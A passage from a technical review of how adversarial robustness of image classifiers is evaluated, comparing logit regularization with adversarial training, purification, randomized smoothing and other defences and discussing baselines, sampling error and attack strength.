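Even with the dataset and the attack fixed, adversarial training can produce networks of quite different strength. Two groups used it on SVHN and tested the resulting networks with the same attack, ten steps of 3/255 within a budget of 12/255. Kannan and colleagues got 44.4% accuracy under attack and 96.9% on clean images, while Summers and Dinneen got 39.6% and 85.3%. Clean logit pairing scored 39.1% under this attack, which is 5.3 points below the first baseline but only half a point below the second.

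The groups used different small networks and trained them differently. Kannan and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in each batch, whereas Summers and Dinneen used only attacked images for their main baselines. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen found that dropping the clean images lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by about as much. Under ten steps of PGD, their label-smoothed network looked nearly as robust as a baseline adversarially trained on the mixture, but it was 4.4 points behind a baseline trained on attacked images alone.

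Dropping clean images from adversarial training does not always help. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, full adversarial training beat the half-and-half version on Tiny ImageNet, 16.3% to 9.4%, but on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16 they scored 6.7% and 7.3% respectively. A fair evaluator would try both and report the better one.

The stopping point of training also affects the baseline. Summers and Dinneen trained their ordinary and smoothed networks for 200 passes through the data but stopped adversarial training after 101. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, by a factor of ten at pass 100. Accuracy under attack tends to rise briefly after such a cut and then drop a little, so stopping early helped the baseline. This is fair, because a baseline should be stopped at its own best point. Giving every method 200 passes would have matched the training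 time but weakened adversarial training.

The choice of baseline can also affect the improvement a paper reports. In their abstract, Kannan and colleagues compare adversarial logit pairing, which scored 27.9% on ImageNet, with an earlier defence that scored 1.5%. Their own multi-step adversarial training, a better baseline, scored 3.9%.

### Results from one dataset

Label smoothing without noise did well only under ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. The table compares its results with those of the baselines that Summers and Dinneen adversarially trained on the same data.

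| Dataset | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 41.7% | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 23.9% |
| SVHN | 97.0% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 39.6% |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same architecture, budget and attack. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, adversarial training lost about half of its accuracy under attack, and smoothing lost nearly all of its own. Smoothing also reduced clean accuracy by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100, compared with half a point on CIFAR-10. The SVHN test used a smaller network and a budget more than 50% larger, so that row combines the effects of several changes.

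Kannan and colleagues measured the 1.6% for smoothing on ImageNet under a targeted attack with a budget of up to 16/255. Testing smoothing only on CIFAR-10, with a short attack, would have made it look like a promising defence. At a minimum, a claim about image classifiers in general needs a second dataset with many more classes.

### Clean accuracy

Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy when the attacker may leave the image unchanged, and a defence can raise one by giving up some of the other. Ranking networks by accuracy under attack alone can also place one whose training failed above one that classifies clean images well. When strong squeezing made training collapse on MNIST, the network of Shafahi and colleagues had 12.93% accuracy on clean digits and 9.40% under attack. Their network trained with label smoothing and no noise had 99.37% and 0.00%.

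How much clean accuracy is worth depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a share $a$ of the images, a network with clean accuracy $C$ and accuracy $R$ under attack is right on

$$(1-a)\,C + a\,R$$

of them. Take the smoothed CIFAR-10 network of Summers and Dinneen, with 86.9% on clean images and 7.2% under 1,000 steps of PGD, and their adversarially trained one, with 75.8% and 45.2%. The smoothed network makes fewer mistakes overall as long as $a$ is below 23%. That sounds like a good argument for smoothing, but their undefended network, with 87.4% and 0.0%, also beats adversarial training up to 20%. Nearly all of the smoothed network's advantage when attacks are rare is the advantage of having no defence.

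Kannan and colleagues mention that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, to 72%, but their tables for that dataset give only accuracy under attack. So a reader can't run this calculation for the networks with label smoothing and mixup in those tables.

### The best of many settings

Developers usually train a defence many times with different settings, and a published baseline comes with one. Suppose a developer tries several settings and measures the accuracy $A_i$ of each under the test attack. One can write

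$$A_i = R_i + G_i + e_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the true robust accuracy, $G_i$ is the share of images that survive only because the attack missed an adversarial example, and $e_i$ is the sampling error. The setting with the highest $A_i$ is likely to have a high $R_i$, but also a high $G_i$ and a lucky $e_i$.

Picking the best of several settings by test score inflates that score through luck. If 19 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would on average score 1.8 standard errors above its true accuracy, or about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 2.9 with 1,000. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the networks are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated.

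Selecting for a high $G_i$ can do far more damage. Shafahi and colleagues tested 19 regularized CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy. Seven scored above their single adversarially trained baseline (45.84%), and the median of the 19 was 43.00%. Some of the networks ranked high because this attack worked badly on them. If each network instead gets the lower of its scores under the cross-entropy and the logit difference, only two of the 19 beat the baseline, and the smoothed network that came first drops to seventh place.

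This check is possible because Shafahi and colleagues published all 19 results. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on images set aside for the purpose, using the strongest attack available, and then running the chosen network on the test images once. Adversarial training should get the same number of attempts.

### Sampling error

For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

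$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000, the size of the full CIFAR-10 test set. For the difference between two networks tested on separate samples, the standard errors are 2.2 and 0.7 points. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice its standard error to be taken seriously, so separate samples of 1,000 images are hardly enough to distinguish defences less than 4.5 points apart.

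The tutorial for Croce and colleagues' software gives an extreme example of the effect of a small sample. It attacks a network on 50 images with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack and finds an accuracy of 52.00%, while the full suite on the full test set gives 59.53%. The weaker attack should have given the higher accuracy, so chance must explain the whole gap. A gap of this size is unsurprising, since the standard error for 50 images is 6.9 points. On ImageNet, where their example evaluation uses 5,000 images, the top two networks on the leaderboard have accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%. If both were tested on 5,000 images, they differ by only six images.

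Sampling error can change how one reads the logit pairing results. On the 1,000 images that Mosbach and colleagues tested, adversarial logit pairing beat full adversarial training on MNIST by 88.9% to 88.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adversarial training's lead over squeezing on CIFAR-10, 6.7% to 1.7%, is too large to put down to chance, because the standard error is smaller near zero and comes to 0.9 points for this difference. Summers and Dinneen interpreted their SPSA results as a real gain in robustness, but adversarial logit pairing led adversarial training by only 0.7 points on 1,000 images. The full test would have taken about 90 hours.

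Testing both networks on the same images gives a sharper comparison. If only the first network is right on $b$ images and only the second on $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With 1,000 images, $b = 60$ and $c = 40$, the difference is 2.0 points and its standard error is 1.0 point, less than half the standard error for separate samples. This calculation requires the results for each image, so it cannot be done from two published percentages alone.

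None of these formulas includes the variation between training runs. Shafahi and colleagues list one MNIST setting twice (noise of 0.5 without a penalty), apparently from separate runs. Accuracy under PGD on the logit difference was 17.52% in one and 19.64% in the other. Two runs are too few to estimate the typical variation well, but a two-point lead from one run of each method is weak evidence that one method is more robust.

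### The present level of adversarial training

Many papers on logit regularization compare their defences with the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017. Adversarial training has since improved a great deal, and that network was already 29th in the late-2020 copy of RobustBench. The table gives some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. WideResNet is a family of networks, and the two numbers after the name give the depth and the width. Adversarial weight perturbation is a version of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

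| Training | Year | Network | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 2020 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in the 2026 copy | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

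The 2026 copy dates from May, but its newest CIFAR-10 entries are from 2024, so it may be missing better networks. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the best entry is a large transformer, a newer type of network, with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96% robust accuracy, and an ordinary ResNet-50 has 0.00%.

The first three rows of the table show why the 2017 baseline is no longer enough. They share an architecture and used no extra training images, yet robust accuracy rose by 12 points. A new defence could beat the 2017 baseline by 10 points and still be worse than adversarial training from 2020 on the same network and data.

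The best entry, by contrast, is too strong to be a fair baseline. It is a far larger network, and many of the top entries used additional or artificially generated training images. A small network with a logit penalty could lose to it by 30 points, and we would learn nothing about the penalty. For the WideResNet-28-10 that Shafahi and colleagues used, the best listed robust accuracy is 67.73%, with 92.16% on clean images. Their squeezed networks scored about 90% to 93% on clean images, so their advantage in clean accuracy has largely disappeared too, at least against networks trained with more data.

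### A fair version of the CIFAR-100 comparison

The CIFAR-100 experiment would be worth repeating, because squeezing kept a clear lead even after 200 attack steps. A fair version would change most of the setup but could keep the WideResNet-28-10, the budget of 8/255 and the original 50,000 training images, with 5,000 of them set aside for choosing settings.

| Choice | As published | Fair version |
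|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD and TRADES, plus a fast version for equal computing time |
| Gaussian noise | On the squeezed networks | Also on a network without a penalty, and tried with adversarial training |
| Settings | Two squeezing runs, one baseline | Ten settings for each method, with failed runs counted in the cost |
| Stopping point | Fixed number of updates for squeezing | The best on the 5,000 images, for each method |
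| Attack | PGD on the cross-entropy | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack with many restarts |
| Repetition | One run per setting | Three runs of each chosen setting |

The evaluator would attack all 10,000 test images, count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, and report clean accuracy beside the result. The evaluator would compare the methods twice, once with about 29 hours of training for each, as long as the longer squeezing run took, and once with each trained until it stops improving on the images set aside. With robust accuracies near 27%, a lead of less than about 1.3 percentage points could be due to the choice of test images alone.

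On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, adversarial weight perturbation has 60.38% clean accuracy and 28.86% robust accuracy, on a slightly deeper network than the squeezed one. The squeezed network has 70.21% clean accuracy and at most 26.00% under attack. If stronger attacks left the 26.00% almost unchanged, squeezing would give up about three points of robustness for ten points of clean accuracy, which many users would accept. If they lowered it to a few percent, as they did for the squeezed CIFAR-10 network of Mosbach and colleagues, users would have little reason to choose squeezing over ordinary training.

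## Comparing logit regularization with other kinds of defence

Like any ordinary network, a trained logit-regularized network needs one pass per image, always gives the same answer for the same image and has a gradient that an attacker can compute, so AutoAttack can be used on it unchanged. Many other defences that avoid adversarial training lack one of these properties. Some add random noise, some clean the image before classifying it, and some come with a proof of robustness. Even with a strong attack and a matched baseline, it may not be possible to rank them all under one protocol, because their published figures often measure different quantities.

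### The leaderboard's entry rules

The RobustBench leaderboard mostly avoids the problem by accepting only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image and that use neither randomness nor an optimization loop when they classify.

Croce and colleagues give a reason for each rule. A network that first rounds pixel values to a few levels has zero gradients almost everywhere, which leaves only gradient-free attacks, and these tend to be weaker. Randomness makes the gradients noisy and can change the answer from one run to the next. With an optimization loop, the gradient is very hard to compute or takes a great deal of computation, so evaluators have to write a special attack for each defence. The maintainers also require a public paper and ask developers to share the trained weights.

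The maintainers think that defences that break these rules without offering a provable guarantee often make gradient-based attacks harder but don't make the network much more robust. The rules exclude some defences that may be sound, and Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

Logit-regularized networks meet all three rules, but the result can still be inaccurate. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack, its query attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. One network that triggered the warning had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. Squeezed networks could well trigger it too, since Square Attack greatly reduced the accuracy of those trained on MNIST.

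### Networks with random answers

A randomized network may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a new definition. The closest equivalent finds, for each image, the lowest probability of a correct answer that any allowed perturbation can cause, and averages these probabilities:

$$R_{\text{rand}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \Pr_r\big(\text{correct answer on } x_i + \delta\big)$$

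Here $r$ stands for the network's random choices. For a deterministic network, each probability is 0 or 1, so the formula gives ordinary robust accuracy.

Some papers use other definitions, which can give very different results. Suppose the most damaging perturbation of an image causes an error on 20% of runs. The formula above gives the image a score of 0.8. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one error, the probability that the network classifies it correctly every time is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. A majority vote over 11 runs, however, is correct 98.8% of the time.

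Random errors can also make a network look less robust than it is. If a network misclassifies an image on 1% of runs whatever the attacker does, it has a 98% chance of making at least one mistake in 400 runs. If an evaluator checks the answer at each of 400 attack steps and stops at the first error, they would probably count the attack on this image as successful. They can correct for this by testing the final perturbed image again on fresh runs.

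Randomness also disturbs the attacker's search. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $K$ runs with independent random choices $r_1, \dots, r_K$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x, y; r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(x, y; r_k)$$

Suppose the true average gradient at a pixel is 1, and single runs vary around it normally with a standard deviation of 5. One run gives the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 20 runs 81%, and the average of 100 runs 98%. PGD relies on these signs, so averaging too few runs can make a randomized network look robust. The computation grows in proportion to the number of runs $K$, and 100 attack steps with 20 runs each take 2,000 gradient computations per image.

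AutoAttack's version for randomized networks runs APGD on the cross-entropy and untargeted DLR losses, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), which uses it with 20 EOT samples. This version leaves out the targeted DLR attack, FAB and Square Attack. For two networks with smoothed labels, switching from untargeted to targeted DLR had lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The randomized version is therefore likely to give higher robust accuracy than the standard suite, even if the randomness itself doesn't interfere with the attacks.

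Averaging can also hide a good attack. If the gradient points towards a brighter pixel on half of the runs and a darker one on the other half, the average may be close to zero, even though either change would fool the network on some runs. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging fails this way on defences that clean the image with random noise, and propose attacking selected runs instead.

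### An ensemble over several resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, shows how far AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a randomized network. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Classifiers attached to several intermediate layers each produce logits. A rule called CrossMax combines these logits so that one overconfident layer can't determine the prediction. It subtracts each layer's largest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's largest value across the layers, and takes the third-highest value for each class.

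Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed to offer what supporters of logit regularization had hoped for. It needed no adversarial training and only one pass per image, and its developers reported more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024) trained it with the official code and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks in the table build on one another.

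| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and samples, and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when the evaluators made adversarial images on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tested them on the real defence. CrossMax had masked the gradients. The evaluators used only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for the last row, but chance cannot explain a fall of 50 points. The new test does not cover the larger models for which the developers had reported somewhat higher figures, because the developers did not release them.

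Two of the checks in this evaluation would also suit logit-regularized networks. In the first, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the network's final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the modified network. The attack found these examples for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

The other check is how the perturbations look. Attacks on this defence produced recognizable features of the target class, such as parts of a cat, as they do on many robust networks. The developers took this as a good sign, but the defence was not robust. A meaningful-looking gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness, as is a smooth loss plot.

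Evaluators make mistakes too. Fort found that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

### Purification before classification

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the perturbation from the image. The best-known version, DiffPure (2022), uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images one small step at a time. DiffPure first mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\eta$,

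$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta,$$

then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, there is too little noise to drown the perturbation. If it is too small, the noise destroys the content of the image as well.

An attacker with full access has to fool the purifier and the classifier together. If the purifier $P$ consists of $T$ steps with Jacobian matrices $J_1, \dots, J_T$, which record how each step's output changes with its input, the chain rule gives

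$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_T^\top \,\nabla_u L(u), \qquad u = P(x).$$

An attack that uses only the last factor, the classifier's own gradient, finds perturbations that the purifier may remove. But computing the whole product normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Early evaluators therefore used approximations.

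*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compares several ways of computing gradients for attacks on DiffPure, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the purifier with something simpler when it computes gradients. The adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, so it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim's own method attacks a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that the full gradient fits in memory.

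| Attack on DiffPure | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Simplified purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

With a better gradient, the same attack lowered accuracy by a further 27.5 points. PGD also lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points more than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack on deterministic networks. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's difficulties with purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

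Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which scored 70.47% under AutoAttack and 55.82% under PGD with EOT. An adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture scored 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, their purifier scored 42.15% and the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested scored 39.11%, though the attack used only 20 steps. Adding a purifier could harm an already robust classifier. It lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

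Later evaluators found that even these attacks were too weak. *ADBM* (2024) points out that the surrogate process does not give the full gradient, and that an attack that did compute it used too few steps or EOT samples. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identifies errors in the programs that earlier attackers used to compute exact gradients. In some, rounding made the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others ignored the gradient through guidance, a correction that keeps the purified image close to the input.

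Earlier tests had also purified each final image only once. After correcting the gradients and testing several purifications per image, Kassis and colleagues report that robustness fell below 17.19%. They count an image as broken if any purification fails, so part of the drop from DiffPure's earlier figures comes from this stricter definition. They also argue that attackers don't need special methods for purifiers, because in their tests the modifications in *DiffHammer* and *DiffAttack* made attacks weaker than ordinary gradient-based attacks with correct gradients. Their explanation is that the ordinary attacks steer the diffusion model itself, a neural network with its own weaknesses, into producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

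A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness against attacks with a fixed per-pixel budget. Kassis and colleagues then reduced the vote's accuracy to about zero with low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together. Their attack limits how different the image looks and does not respect the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, so its results are not comparable with figures at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) confirms the 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure and reports that its own purifier resists the attack much better, in a test on 64 images.

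A comparison between a purifier and logit regularization should use the purifier's average probability of a correct answer over many fresh purifications, under an attack with exact gradients. It should also state the computing time per image, because logit regularization adds none when classifying an image, while DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times before the image reaches the classifier.

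### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but in a way that allows a proof. It takes an ordinary classifier $f$, runs it on many copies of the image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most frequent class. If $f$ gives the top class with probability $p > 1/2$ under this noise, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

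$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this guarantee in 2019.

The reasoning starts from the worst classifier that is consistent with $p$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the centre of the noise. Of all the regions that contain a share $p$ of the original noise, the one that loses most after the shift is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The share left after the shift is

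$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. No property of $f$ enters except $p$, so the proof works for any network, however irregular its loss surface.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. A perturbation of norm 0.2 could lower the top class's share of the vote from 90% to 68% at worst, which is still a majority.

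That radius is small by the leaderboard's standards. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\varepsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or $55.4\,\varepsilon$. A radius of 0.32 therefore covers every perturbation of up to 0.0058 per value, or about 1.5 levels out of 255. Covering the usual 8 levels would take a radius of 1.74.

The radius grows only slowly as the class becomes more certain. In practice $p$ is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate a lower limit from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993. At $\sigma = 0.25$ this gives a radius of 0.95, enough for 4.4 levels. Stronger noise extends the radius, but it also makes images harder to classify.

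The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least that radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the figures for logit regularization are upper bounds. If one defence has a certified accuracy of 40% and another has 50% accuracy under attack, either could be the more robust. The two can be ranked if the certified accuracy of the first is higher than the accuracy under attack of the second. For example, Fu and colleagues' smoothed-label network had at most 0.15% robust accuracy at 8/255, so any classifier with a higher certified accuracy at the same budget and in the same norm is more robust.

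Label smoothing and randomized smoothing have little in common despite their similar names. Randomized smoothing is closer to the work of Shafahi and colleagues, who trained networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise, because it also needs a network that can handle noisy images. One could run one of their networks on noisy copies of an image and certify the vote among its predictions. But the certificate would apply only to that vote, not to the single pass on a clean image that Shafahi and colleagues tested.

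### Gradient penalties and Lipschitz bounds

An input-gradient penalty acts directly on the quantity that logit regularization tries to reduce indirectly. A common form adds the squared norm of the loss gradient to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|_2^2$$

Training needs an extra backward pass to differentiate the gradient, but no attack. The finished network is deterministic, so it requires the same tests as a logit-regularized one, and their figures can be compared directly. The same doubt applies to it, since the loss may still rise steeply a short distance from the training images.

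A Lipschitz-bounded network has a limit on its steepness everywhere. Its designers restrict each layer so that the whole logit vector can change by at most $C$ times the $\ell_2$ size of any change to the image. The difference between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,C$ times that size, so a logit gap of $m$ guarantees the answer within a radius of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,C}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $m = 1$, the radius is 0.71, or about 3.3 levels per pixel on CIFAR-10. This certificate takes one pass and no sampling. It gives a lower bound, and an evaluator can also run AutoAttack on such a network to compare it with a logit-regularized one.

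### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

Habibi and colleagues report high accuracy under attack for a network trained without adversarial examples and used without purification. Their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, changes both the architecture and the training. The units of the network are arrows of length 1, which turn under the influence of the image and of neighbouring arrows. Each update of an arrow $u_i$ has the form

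$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{u_i + \gamma\,\Delta u_i}{\|u_i + \gamma\,\Delta u_i\|}, \qquad \Delta u_i = \Omega_i u_i + \operatorname{Proj}_{u_i}\!\Big(s_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,u_j\Big).$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ rotates the arrow, $s_i$ is the signal from the image, and the $J_{ij}$ are learned connections. The projection keeps only the part of the pull that turns the arrow. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back. The network first learns to predict one altered version of an image from another without using labels, then trains on labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy.

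The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's randomized version with 20 EOT samples and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under this attack was 76.63% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five trained networks, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.81%. They list 71.29% for DiffPure under the same kind of attack.

The architecture seems to matter most. Under attack, the oscillating network without the predictive training scored 64.98%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.31%, or 0.17% with the predictive training. The settings also matter. When the arrows had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. The appendix lists identical settings for two runs that scored 75.85% and 30.13% under attack, so either the table contains a mistake or the outcome depends heavily on chance.

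The lead over DiffPure means little by itself, because better attacks have since lowered DiffPure's figure so far. With PGD and EOT, the lead would in fact be larger, at 76.10% to 46.84%, although Lee and Kim used more steps and EOT samples on DiffPure. What matters is how close the new figures are to the true robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking on CIFAR-10:

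| Attack, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD with EOT, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD with EOT, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 76.63% |
| PGD images made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Some of these results are reassuring: longer attacks were more effective, with most of the gain in the first 50 steps, and Square Attack was less effective than the gradient-based attacks. But adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50, without any access to the defended network, caused it to misclassify more often than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack must therefore have missed a perturbation that works on at least about 6% of the test images. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the measured robustness further.

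The 70.59% is therefore a better estimate than the headline 76.63%, and combining the attacks image by image would probably give an even lower figure. Using 70.59% also reduces the apparent benefit of predictive training from 11.7 points to 5.6, because the lowest figure for the oscillating network without predictive training is still 64.98%.

Habibi and colleagues warn against comparing 76.63% with the 73.71% and 75.28% they list for the leading adversarially trained networks, because those networks were tested with the standard AutoAttack. They present the leaderboard's figures only as context. The same caution applies to their estimate that training took 358 times less computation than for one of the leading networks, since the networks and training data also differ.

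A deterministic variant, in which the arrows always start in the same directions, had 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% under attack, so the network's robustness does not seem to come from the random start. But the second figure comes from the protocol of the main experiments, which leaves out the targeted attack, FAB and Square Attack. Testing the variant with the standard suite, and then with an adaptive attack that starts from images that already fool a ResNet-50, would allow a fairer comparison with a logit-regularized network.

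### Matching the test to the defence

No single attack suits all these defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of nine sources, likewise finds no unified procedure for deterministic and randomized defences. It is more realistic to use the same threat model and the same definition of the reported quantity throughout, and to choose an attack that fits each defence's mechanism. The table lists the attack that each kind of defence needs and the quantity to compare with a logit-regularized network's result at the same budget.

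| Kind of defence | Required attack | Comparable quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Logit regularization | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack with many restarts | Share of images that survive every attack (upper bound) |
| Input-gradient penalty | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack with many restarts | Share of images that survive every attack (upper bound) |
| Randomized network | PGD and APGD with enough EOT samples, targeted losses, and images made on simplified copies | Average probability of a correct answer on fresh runs (upper bound) |
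| Diffusion purification | PGD with EOT and exact gradients through every step | Average probability of a correct answer over many purifications (upper bound) |
| Randomized smoothing | None for the certificate; PGD with EOT on the vote for an upper bound | Certified accuracy, converted to the same norm (lower bound) |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | None for the certificate; AutoAttack for an upper bound | Accuracy under AutoAttack, with certified accuracy as the lower bound |
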